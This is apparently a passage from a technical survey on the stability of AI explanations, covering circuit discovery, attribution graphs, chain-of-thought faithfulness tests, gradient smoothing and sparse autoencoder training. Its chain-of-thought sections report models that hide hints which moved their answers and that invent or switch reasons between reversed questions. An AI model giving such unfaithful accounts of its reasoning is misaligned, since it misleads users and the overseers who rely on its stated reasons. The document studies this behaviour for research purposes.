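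The coarser test can also hide flips. Suppose a component sends signals along ten edges, and one circuit includes only the first edge while another includes only the second. The test leaves all ten switched on for both circuits, so they get the same score even if the model needs only the first edge. Explanations that cite edges therefore need the strict test, though the coarser one is fair for explanations that cite whole components.

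### Sentences that may use different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words of the prompt but kept its structure. Changing the structure seems to have a larger effect. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Swapping the first two names to begin the sentence "When John and Mary" doesn't change its meaning or the correct answer.

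Their method traces a separate circuit for each prompt by finding the incoming signals that cause an attention head to attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names, and other changes of wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more groups, which followed the wording. Other researchers have called these groups prompt families.

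The two groups in GPT-2 small often share components. One attention head helps to copy the correct name in both, but receives very different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses that mark. When the correct name comes first, the copying head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. An explanation that cited only components would include this head both times and would not show the change. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already found subtle differences between the two name orders in circuits built from SAE features.

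Redundancy is a less likely explanation here than with ACDC. Franco and colleagues' method keeps removing signals until the head no longer attends to the word. If either of two signals is enough on its own, the method has to remove both, so it cites both. But a language model wrote the signals' descriptions, and only 63% of GPT-2 small's signals passed a statistical test of whether their descriptions fitted. Bayat Makou and colleagues also point out that nobody tested whether a circuit from one group works on prompts from the other.

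Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a sharper division with another method in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They compared the circuits that GPT-2 small uses to match verbs with subjects in sentences built from different templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none between groups. The low overlap is probably not due to chance, because new examples from the same group would have produced much more. Wu and colleagues conclude that there may be no single circuit that explains how a model performs a task, since people can phrase the task in countless ways.

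### How much EAP-IG circuits vary

Patching every edge in a large model takes a long time, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduces EAP-IG, which scores edges much as Integrated Gradients scores pixels, with the corrupted prompt as the reference. It then builds a circuit from the edges with the highest scores.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.799 when found from paraphrased prompts and 0.790 when found from newly generated datasets. The overlap fell to 0.561 when the researchers drew random samples with replacement from the original dataset.

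Paraphrasing therefore seems to have changed the circuits less than resampling did. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers paraphrased the prompts for only two of the three tasks.

The average of 0.799 seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding of almost no overlap between groups of templates. But Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over whole datasets, which may hide differences between templates. Some paraphrases may also have left a prompt in the same group.

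Only some of the variation comes from estimating the effects. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 small by patching every edge, the effect of a typical edge still varied between prompts by about half its average size. With a gradient estimate, the variation often exceeded the average. Wu and colleagues found that a better scoring rule made circuits from different samples at least as similar as EAP-IG did, and often more similar. Better methods can therefore reduce the variation, but some remains because an edge's actual effect differs between prompts.

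The researcher's settings can affect the circuit even more than the prompts do. For one task in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG with two combinations of settings. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so neither can be the only correct circuit.

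Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 random samples of the data. This threshold measures how far a reader can rely on the list of edges, but not whether the model changed, since Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits performed the same function with overlaps below 0.4. Repeated runs can also help build a steadier circuit, as in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026).

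### Adding one word to a question

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) appended one word to questions from three standard tests of science, arithmetic and general knowledge. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or rude, with three levels of rudeness. They then built attribution graphs for three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

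For each question, they measured how much each node's activation varied across the versions. They called the steadiest quarter core nodes and the most variable quarter variant nodes. The table shows the average change after adding a word.

| | Core nodes | Randomly chosen nodes | Variant nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in activation | 41% | 122% | 202% |
| Change in influence on the answer | 40% | 45% | 49% |

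The first row exaggerates the difference between the groups because the researchers sorted the nodes by how much their activation varied. The second row is a fairer test, and the gap there is small. On the general-knowledge questions, the influence of variant nodes changed less than that of core nodes. So a node's influence on the answer can change a lot even when its activation is steady.

On the science questions, variant nodes gained 17% in influence after a polite word and 70% after a very rude one, while core nodes lost 27% and 24% respectively. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words redirect computation away from stable reasoning. Core nodes still had more influence on average than variant nodes for every kind of word on all three tests. The changes were also very small, at most about a tenth of the standard deviation across nodes.

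Many of the newly active features responded to the added word itself. In the examples that Shimgekar and colleagues list, the strongest feature after "please" usually responded to "please" and similar words, and in two of the models "banana" had its own feature. An explanation that cites "banana" because someone typed it is accurate, but the citation isn't evidence that the model solved the problem differently. A tester should set such features aside before counting flips. The researchers also left the graphs unpruned, so they measured changes in strength, not which nodes would remain after pruning.

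Some of the internal changes were probably real, because the answers changed too. When models had to answer with a single token, a random word lowered accuracy in all seven models tested, by 7% to 36% of its original level. The drop was largest in Gemma-2-2B, from 24.4% to 15.7%, and only the drop in Llama-3.2-1B could have been chance. When the models could answer freely, most effects were smaller and could have been chance. The largest reliable drop from a random word was 10%, in Qwen2.5-7B. The internal changes might also be smaller when models answer freely, but nobody built graphs for those answers.

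Attribution graphs trace a replacement model, in which SAE-like features stand in for some of the original components, so a flip in the graph could reflect a change that happened only in the replacement. Shimgekar and colleagues checked that the replacements were about as accurate as the originals, with a difference of at most 4.7 percentage points, but that is a large gap when accuracy is below 30%. Adding a random word barely changed the original Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy, from 28.0% to 28.3%, but lowered its replacement's from 29.3% to 23.7%.

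### Telling a changed mechanism from a changed description

Comparing overlaps is a useful first step if the tester also knows how much circuits from fresh samples of unchanged prompts overlap. The overlap fell sharply when the rule changed in the two-rule task, but hardly at all when the words changed in the copying task. Even a large fall isn't conclusive, because a circuit-finding algorithm may consistently select one of two redundant routes for one kind of prompt and the other route for another kind.

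Testing each circuit on the other version of the prompt is more informative. The tester should keep only the cited edges and report the two results separately. If both circuits fail on the other version, they probably describe different mechanisms. If only one fails, it may be too small, so the tester should repeat the test with circuits of equal size. If both succeed, each circuit is sufficient for both versions, though the model may have used a different mechanism for each.

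To find out which parts the model relied on, a tester has to remove them from the full model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* with two attribution graphs of the same prompt. One graph explained how Gemma-2-2B came to represent a text as toxic, and the other explained its next token. Removing the features found only in the first graph cut the model's internal toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the second changed the next token every time but lowered the score only to 101.8. The two graphs therefore described different mechanisms.

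A tester can compare two versions of a prompt by removing the parts of the model cited only for the first version and checking the effect on both, then doing the reverse. If each removal harms only the version whose explanation cited those parts, the mechanism has changed. It also helps to remove an equal number of randomly chosen parts for comparison, since removing enough of any parts will damage a model.

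Removing redundant parts one at a time can make them look unimportant, so the test should also remove them together. In the example with edges A and B, removing either edge alone has little effect on either version, but removing both raises the divergence to 2.00 on both versions. The model relies on the same pair each time, so a correct explanation would cite "A or B" for both prompts.

The copying head appears in the circuits for both name orders in GPT-2 small, so neither test is enough if it treats the head as a single unit. The tester would have to replace the signals the head receives under one name order with those it receives under the other. If the head still copies the right name, the two descriptions probably refer to the same mechanism. If it copies the wrong one, the head depends on different information for each order, and the explanation should change when the names swap places.

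## Testing the reasons given in a chain of thought

As the nurse question showed, a chain of thought can cite different reasons on two runs of the same question, because a language model usually picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. The reasons are also written in prose, so someone has to decide which reasons an explanation gives before comparing it with another. A tester can therefore easily mistake random variation or inconsistent reading for a flip.

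### Sampling and comparing reasons

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain of thought is inadequate for studying a model's reasoning, because the model could have written many others. To find out whether a change to a prompt changes the output, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample several answers to each version. They then test whether similarities between the two versions follow a different pattern from similarities within one version. A tester can adapt their method to lists of reasons:

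1. Fix the two inputs, the sampling settings, the number of samples and the list of reasons to look for.
2. Sample the explanations for both inputs.
3. Give them all to one labeller, either a person or a second model, in random order and without showing which input each belongs to. The labeller marks the reasons that each explanation treats as influencing the answer and ignores facts it only mentions.
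4. For every pair of explanations, count the reasons that appear in only one of them.
5. Average this count over pairs from different inputs (B) and over pairs from the same input (W, the mean of the two inputs' averages).
6. Shuffle the explanations between the two groups many times and recompute B − W. If the shuffled groups rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely cause.

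If the explanations cite reason i at a rate of pᵢ for one input and qᵢ for the other, the expected difference is

B − W = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

Suppose the moderation model writes out its reasons, and a tester compares the original comment with two edited versions. Random variation within each input cancels out, leaving only the change in how often the model cites each reason. The numbers in this example are invented.

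| | Original | Synonym swap | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites threat | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cites insult | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Cites sarcasm | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Cites politics | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B, compared with the original | – | 1.36 | 1.52 |
| W | – | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| B − W | – | 0.02 | 0.50 |

After the synonym swap, an explanation differs from an explanation of the original comment by 1.36 reasons on average. Two explanations of the same comment differ by almost as much, so the swap accounts for little of that difference. The paraphrase, however, changes which reasons the model tends to give.

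Three samples per input are too few for the shuffling test. There are only 20 ways to split six explanations into two groups of three, and swapping the groups gives the same result, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. The tester should also repeat the comparison using only explanations that reach the same answer, because a model that changes its answer will usually change its reasons too.

The choice of labeller can matter as much as the choice of inputs. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three automatic classifiers on whether 10,276 explanations acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them, a keyword search combined with language-model judges in 82.6%, and a single stricter model in 69.7%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, two of the classifiers differed by 30.6 percentage points. A labeller that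 searches for the word "insult" may miss "it calls him a fool" and report a flip when only the wording of the explanation has changed.

### Three different tests

Researchers test chains of thought in three ways that are easy to confuse.

| What the tester does | What the tester records | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the question | The new answer and reasons | Whether the reasons depend on the wording |
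| Changes the written reasoning | The new answer | Whether the answer depends on the text of the reasoning |
| Adds a hint that points to an answer | Whether the explanation mentions the hint | Whether the explanation leaves out something that moved the answer |

Changing the question is the only direct test of whether the stated reasons flip. A model can mention every hint and still give different reasons when the question is paraphrased. It can also give the same reasons every time without ever mentioning what influenced its answer.

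### Small and large changes to the question

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, require a model's answer to stay the same under negligible edits and to change under strong ones. They tested four small models on 230 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. GPT-4o-mini edited each question by adding at least one mistake, and Gemini 3 Flash rated the edit from 0 to 3. A rating of 0 means the edit doesn't interfere with the original reasoning, and 3 means it clearly shifts support to another of the listed answers. Gemini's ratings of question edits had a correlation of 0.885 with a person's.

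For edits of strength s, the flip rate is

FR(s) = (edits of strength s that changed the answer) / (all edits of strength s).

FR counts how often a model's answer changes, but not whether its reasons change. A good model has a low FR(0), for negligible edits, and a high FR(3), for strong ones. Nearly all the models changed their answers often after strong edits to the question, but they also changed them after negligible edits, frequently more than 20% of the time. Le and colleagues also edited single steps of the written reasoning. The table gives FR(3) − FR(0) in percentage points, with question edits before the slash and reasoning edits after it.

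| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6 / 70.7 | 37.8 / 45.2 | 12.6 / 96.0 | 37.2 / 37.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.9 / 36.2 | 47.7 / 45.9 | 41.0 / 23.2 | 57.8 / 55.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 63.3 / 34.5 | 59.1 / 53.7 | 43.5 / 36.1 | 53.2 / 53.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.5 / 24.7 | 53.0 / 34.7 | 60.9 / 47.2 | 42.3 / 50.1 |

These differences can hide how a model failed. A model that changes its answer after 90% of strong edits and 50% of negligible ones gets the same score as a model with rates of 40% and 0%, though the first is far too sensitive to negligible edits. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, strong edits to the question changed the answer 84% of the time, and strong edits to the reasoning changed it 29% of the time. Subtracting the scores in the table from these rates gives about 15% and 4% for negligible edits.

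The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so chance doesn't explain the flips after question edits. But an edit rated 0 isn't necessarily a paraphrase. One question asked about the masses of a litre of feathers and a litre of iron nails, and the edit changed the nails to two litres. The nails are still heavier, so the answer should have stayed the same, but the model switched its answer to the feathers. An explanation of the edited question could rightly mention the larger volume.

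In the main test, the models answered the edited questions without writing any reasoning. Le and colleagues got similar flip rates in a second run that asked for reasoning, but they didn't compare the reasons. Their results show how often a tester will have to deal with changed answers, but not how often the reasons change when the answer stays the same.

Larger models have the same problem to some degree. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found that 13 models' answers to factual and mathematical questions often depended on the exact wording. Models got many questions wrong after a paraphrase that they had answered correctly in the original form. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five newer model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases.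 With only ten pairs, the true rates could differ from the measured ones by about 20 percentage points.

### Contradictory reasons for a question and its reversal

Reversing a comparison means the correct answer must change but the relevant facts stay the same. For example, whether the first of two films is older than the second and whether the second is older than the first both depend on the same two release dates. If the explanations cite different release dates for the same film, at least one explanation is wrong.

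Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, put 4,834 such pairs of yes-or-no questions to 15 models and sampled ten answers to each question. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. The model answered no, on the grounds that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

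The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models are from 2024 and 2025.

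Across the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the two explanations used different facts but the same argument in a median of 52% of those pairs, and different arguments but the same facts in a median of 18%. The changes in facts might be failures of memory, with different wording bringing different facts to mind, rather than excuses for an answer the model already favoured, but this can't explain the pairs where the facts stayed the same. The researchers also found that the models' internal activity partly encoded the leaning towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

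These rates don't measure how often a model's reasons change. A model that cited two different release dates for the same film but answered both questions correctly would not be counted. The lowest rates are also uncertain, because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the question pairs are still ambiguous, which is more than the rate for either R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Claude's rate is also low partly because it declined to answer some questions. With a larger thinking budget, it declined fewer and its rate rose slightly, because it sometimes invented reasons where it had previously said it didn't know.

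### Similar reasoning for opposite decisions

An explanation can also fail by staying the same when the decision changes. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models factual questions and a document containing a wrong answer. In one condition, the model answered first, and the user then presented the document as a source they had found. In another, the prompt included an instruction to the model to rely on its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other.

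A sentence encoder then measured the similarity between the explanations from the two conditions, with phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" removed.

| Explanations compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, opposite decisions | 0.784 |
| Same question, same decision | 0.817 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.140 |

If the reasoning hardly changes when the decision is reversed, a reader can't tell from it why the model decided as it did. In the four-outcome table, this is an explanation that hides a switch. The reasons here seem to have stayed the same when something should have changed, which is the opposite of the problem Arcuschin and colleagues found.

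But similarity between whole passages is a poor way to detect one decisive sentence. Suppose an encoder gives equal weight to ten unrelated sentences. Replacing one still leaves a similarity of 0.9, even if the new sentence reverses the argument. When Le and colleagues used the same encoder to measure how much an edit interferes with written reasoning, its distances had almost no correlation with a person's ratings (−0.056).

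An example from Jeripity Venkata shows that two explanations can score as very similar but give different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether Tsutomu Seki was a politician, as the document claimed. Both explanations described him as a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, and their similarity was 0.916. But one added that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, while the other said that the claim didn't match the model's knowledge. Someone listing the reasons in each explanation would notice this difference at once.

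The deleted phrases may also have contained the real reason. These models had to choose between a document and their memory, so a faithful explanation can need a phrase like "the document says". The instruction changed too, and a model could correctly repeat the same facts about Seki while giving the document more weight in one condition than in the other. The experiment therefore shows that most of the text stays the same when the decision changes, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons stay the same.

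GPT-4o was the only model whose explanations showed a statistically reliable drop in similarity when its decision changed (0.132). In five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, GPT-4o stated specific facts when the user presented the document as a source, and expressed uncertainty when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge. For models that produce a separate thinking text, that text was less similar across opposite decisions than the visible explanation was (0.709 against 0.787), mostly because of Gemini.

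### Hints that the explanation leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Those models predate current reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where one had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

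Young then tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. Training that penalises the written reasoning could also change what a model mentions without changing what influences its answer.

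Testers also need to decide which text counts as the explanation. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts, compared with 28.6% of the visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) treats this gap as a sign that models filter what they show to users. Part of the gap may instead arise because thinking texts are usually much longer and may mention a hint only to dismiss it. Still, a user who sees only the answer will often miss an influence that the thinking text mentions.

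Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. They sampled up to 128 explanations per question from three small models and kept those whose answer had moved to the hinted one. If c of these n explanations mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen explanations mentions it is

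1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance came close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B with 16 explanations, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference.

There can be a 0.9 chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentions the hint even when each explanation is unlikely to mention it. If the explanations are independent and equally likely to mention the hint, a 13% chance per explanation is enough, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. At that rate, someone who reads only one explanation will usually not learn about the hint. This gives auditors a reason to sample repeatedly and report how often each influence appears.

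### Editing the reasoning itself

A model might write sensible reasons that have no effect on its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and prompting the model for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer halfway through, the later sentences probably didn't determine it. They could still be accurate, because a model can describe a decision correctly after making it.

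Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figure was 22.3% on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a more difficult set. The written steps seem to have little influence on the answer when a problem is easy for the model.

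*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) found much larger effects on GSM8K, where arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%. But it started from the dataset's solutions, while Jia and Mu edited correct solutions that the model had written itself. Some of the models in *Fragile Thoughts* were also less than half the size of Gemma-2-9B. A model can probably ignore an error more easily when it can solve the problem without help.

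Inserted errors are also unlike anything the model would normally write. Macar and colleagues prefer to regenerate the reasoning from a chosen point until the model produces a version with the property they want to study. In decision-making tasks, they found that outside edits had small and unstable effects compared with this method.

These tests help someone investigating a flip work out what the change in reasons can mean. If the answer depends on the written steps, new reasons may show that the model solved the problem differently. Otherwise, they may only describe the same computation differently.

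### Does longer reasoning reduce sensitivity to the input?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, derive a limit on how far a change in the question can move a model's output after K steps of reasoning. They represent the question as a list of numbers x and the state of the reasoning as another list h. Each step computes a new state f(h, x) from the previous state and the question. Their main assumption is that

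‖f(h₁, x₁) − f(h₂, x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖h₁ − h₂‖ + C‖x₁ − x₂‖, with γ < 1.

Each step therefore shrinks the difference it inherits by at least the factor γ, but can add a new difference because it reads the changed question again. If the question changes by δ, adding up the steps gives

‖change in output‖ ≤ ( Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) ) ‖δ‖,

where A is the largest ratio of output change to input change after the first step. If the output may move by at most R, then with unlimited steps the formula guarantees safety only for input changes up to R(1 − γ)/C. Even endless reasoning therefore comes with no guarantee against larger changes.

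Wang and colleagues also conclude that the limit on the output change falls as the reasoning gets longer, but their own definitions imply that it rises. Reasoning starts from the same blank state for both questions, so the first step can create a difference of at most C‖δ‖, and A is at most C. The limit then rises with every step towards C/(1 − γ) times the input change. With γ = ½ and A = C = 1, the multiplier is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and about 1.94 after four, approaching 2. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning is less stable, since the actual change can be far below the limit, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be more stable.

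In their experiments, answers did vary less between prompts as the number of reasoning steps grew, until the effect levelled off. They tested four models on three datasets and measured the spread of each model's answers, where 0 means every prompt gave the same answer. But the graphs combine all the models, and the stronger models' answers vary less and tend to involve longer reasoning. On mathematics problems, the spread was 0.475 for Llama-2-7B and 0.097 for Qwen3-8B. Some of the apparent benefit of length may therefore come from comparing weak models with strong ones.

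The theorem also doesn't account for how a model generates words. The model has to turn its internal state into particular words before the next step can use them, and a tiny change in probabilities can change the choice from "insult" to "sarcasm". With random sampling, even an identical question can lead to different reasons. The output then changes even though δ is zero, which the inequality rules out.

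## Reducing flips, reporting them, and what each costs

Developers can remove some flips by averaging the scores, retraining the explanation method, or citing only components that pass repeated checks. They can also leave a flip in place and tell the reader how close the decision was. No remedy suits every flip, so an auditor should sort flips by cause before choosing one.

### Sorting the flips in an audit

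Suppose an auditor pairs 100 comments with paraphrases and has people confirm that each paraphrase kept the meaning. The auditor then compares the concepts that a moderation model's explanations cite for the two versions, and the lists differ in 34 pairs (all the numbers in this audit are invented). The auditor works down the table and puts each of these flips in the first group that fits.

| Group | Flips | What to do |
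|---|---|---|
| The list also changes on reruns with the same comment | 9 | Use more samples, or report how often each concept appears |
| The model's output changed | 6 | Keep the flip and examine the model |
| The concepts that changed places were close to the cutoff | 15 | Tell the reader about the near-tie |
| None of these | 4 | Look for a change inside the model |

The first nine flips are no evidence that the wording mattered, because rerunning the same wording also changes the list. The size of this group depends on the number of reruns. If each rerun has a 20% chance of differing from the first list, ten reruns will all match it 11% of the time, and the flip will then be counted in another group.

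In six pairs, the model flagged one version of the comment and passed the other, so it may be correct for their explanations to differ. The change in output was probably an error, since both versions meant the same thing.

In the next fifteen pairs, the output stayed the same, and every concept that joined or left the list scored within 0.03 of the cutoff both times. If the scores are right, the model needs no repair. To check the scores, the auditor should test whether the first explanation predicts how the model responds to the paraphrase in some of these pairs.

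The last four flips came with large changes in the scores but no change in the output. The model may have switched which concepts it uses, as the lender's tree does at three years, or the explanation method may be erratic. Comparing the model's internal representations and applying each explanation to the other input can help tell which happened. If the model switched, the explanation should state the condition for the switch. If the method is erratic, it needs repair. Four flips in 100 pairs is a rough estimate, since the true rate could be from about 1% to 10%.

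A flip near the cutoff that also appears on reruns could go in the first group or the third, so the auditor should publish the order of the checks along with the counts. The 66 pairs without a flip need a spot check too, in case the model switched concepts and the explanation didn't show it.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input:

E(x) = average of ∇f(x + z), where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

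C-LIME, a continuous variant of LIME, uses the same noisy copies but needs only the model's outputs. It fits a linear model to them and reports the slopes as scores. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that with unlimited samples the two methods give feature j the same score:

Eⱼ(x) = cov(aⱼ, f(a)) / σ², where a = x + z.

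This equality holds only for a model whose output has no jumps. The output of the lender's tree is flat except where it jumps, so every gradient that SmoothGrad samples is zero. But C-LIME still gives account age a nonzero score near any age at which the decision changes.

Averaging limits how fast the scores can change. The explanation of x averages over a cloud of points around x, and the explanation of x′ averages over the same cloud shifted slightly. If the two inputs are close, the clouds overlap almost completely, and only the part that doesn't overlap can make the explanations differ. That part grows at most in proportion to the distance between the inputs divided by σ. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, then

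‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ≤ c · (G/σ) · ‖x′ − x‖.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues set c to ½, which is too small for some models. For example, the gradient of f(x) = |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, where the averaged gradient rises at a rate of about 0.8/σ. Setting c to √(2/π), or about 0.8, covers every case. With either value, doubling σ halves the bound, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of features.

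The guarantee applies to the full average, which software can only estimate. For SmoothGrad, halving the error takes four times as many samples, but the number of features hardly affects how many are needed. For C-LIME, the number of samples required in theory grows slightly faster than the number of features. By that requirement, all else equal, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need almost 19,000 times as many samples as a table with 20 columns. In the experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the theory predicts, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than C-LIME.

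To see what averaging does to a real boundary, suppose a lender's scoring model adds nothing for the first three years of account age and one point for each year after that. The gradient score for account age is then 0 below three years and 1 above.

| Account age | Exact score | Averaged, σ = 0.1 years | Averaged, σ = 0.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 0 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2.9 years | 0 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
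| 3.1 years | 1 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 3.5 years | 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Steepest rise per year | A jump | 4.0 | 0.8 |

An applicant whose account is 2.5 years old gains nothing by waiting another month, yet the wider average gives account age 16% of its full score. Making σ five times larger makes the score change a fifth as fast and the blurred zone five times as wide. With a cutoff of 0.5, the flip stays at three years in every column, as it did when smoothing blurred the lender's tree.

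Averaging removes flips that come from kinks much narrower than σ, such as those behind the manipulated saliency maps of the dog. A developer therefore needs a σ larger than the width of the model's accidental kinks and smaller than the distance between its real switches. If that width and distance are about the same, no σ will both remove the kinks and keep the switches sharp.

### When stability costs faithfulness

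Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that if a model is robust, its explanations are robust too, with no loss of faithfulness. If the model isn't robust, averaging it over nearby inputs makes the explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. Tan and Tian prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, and their experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures support it.

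Other papers report the same drawback. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) shows that stronger smoothing moves SmoothGrad maps further from the plain gradient. In return, the maps change less when the model is retrained, which is a different matter from flips. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) point out that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. Methods that smooth out this reliance, such as Grad-CAM, in effect explain a substitute model, and the researchers measure the resulting "explanation gap".

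Departing from the plain gradient can be useful, though. As the cat-shaped map of the dog showed, the average may be better for someone who wants to know what a visible change would do, while someone looking for weaknesses to tiny changes needs the plain gradient.

A developer can also deploy the averaged model, so that the explanation describes the model that makes the decisions. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn that heavy smoothing makes it harder for a classifier to tell classes apart. They smoothed by hiding random parts of the input, and found that mild smoothing made explanations more stable with only a small loss of accuracy.

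### Training for stability

Instead of averaging, developers can train an SAE to keep the same features active when the wording changes. Huang and colleagues, who traced many dropped features to small margins, tried several ways of doing this on an SAE for GPT-2 small with 12,288 features and an active budget of 128. The most successful, rank stabilisation, adds a penalty to the ordinary training:

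1. Take a text x and its paraphrase x′, and list the features that are active on x.
2. On x′, take the eight features just below the cutoff and average their scores, giving more weight to the higher ones. Call the result B.
3. Penalise every feature from the first step whose score on x′ is not at least 0.01 above B.

The penalty for feature i is max(0, 0.01 − (aᵢ(x′) − B)), where aᵢ(x′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase x′. If B is 0.52 and the feature scores 0.50, the penalty is 0.03. It falls to zero once the score reaches 0.53.

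| Training | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a near-tie | Reconstruction error | Working features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.585 | 54.0% | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Agreement between whole active sets | 0.655 | 53.7% | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Wider gap at the cutoff | 0.428 | 26.8% | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Rank stabilisation | 0.707 | 54.4% | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Widening the gap at the cutoff halved the number of near-ties, but it also quadrupled the reconstruction error, left almost a quarter of the features unused and made the rare ones less stable. A wide gap separates whichever features happen to be on either side of the cutoff, but it doesn't keep the same features above it after a paraphrase. Rank stabilisation left near-ties as common as before but changed which features ranked higher in them.

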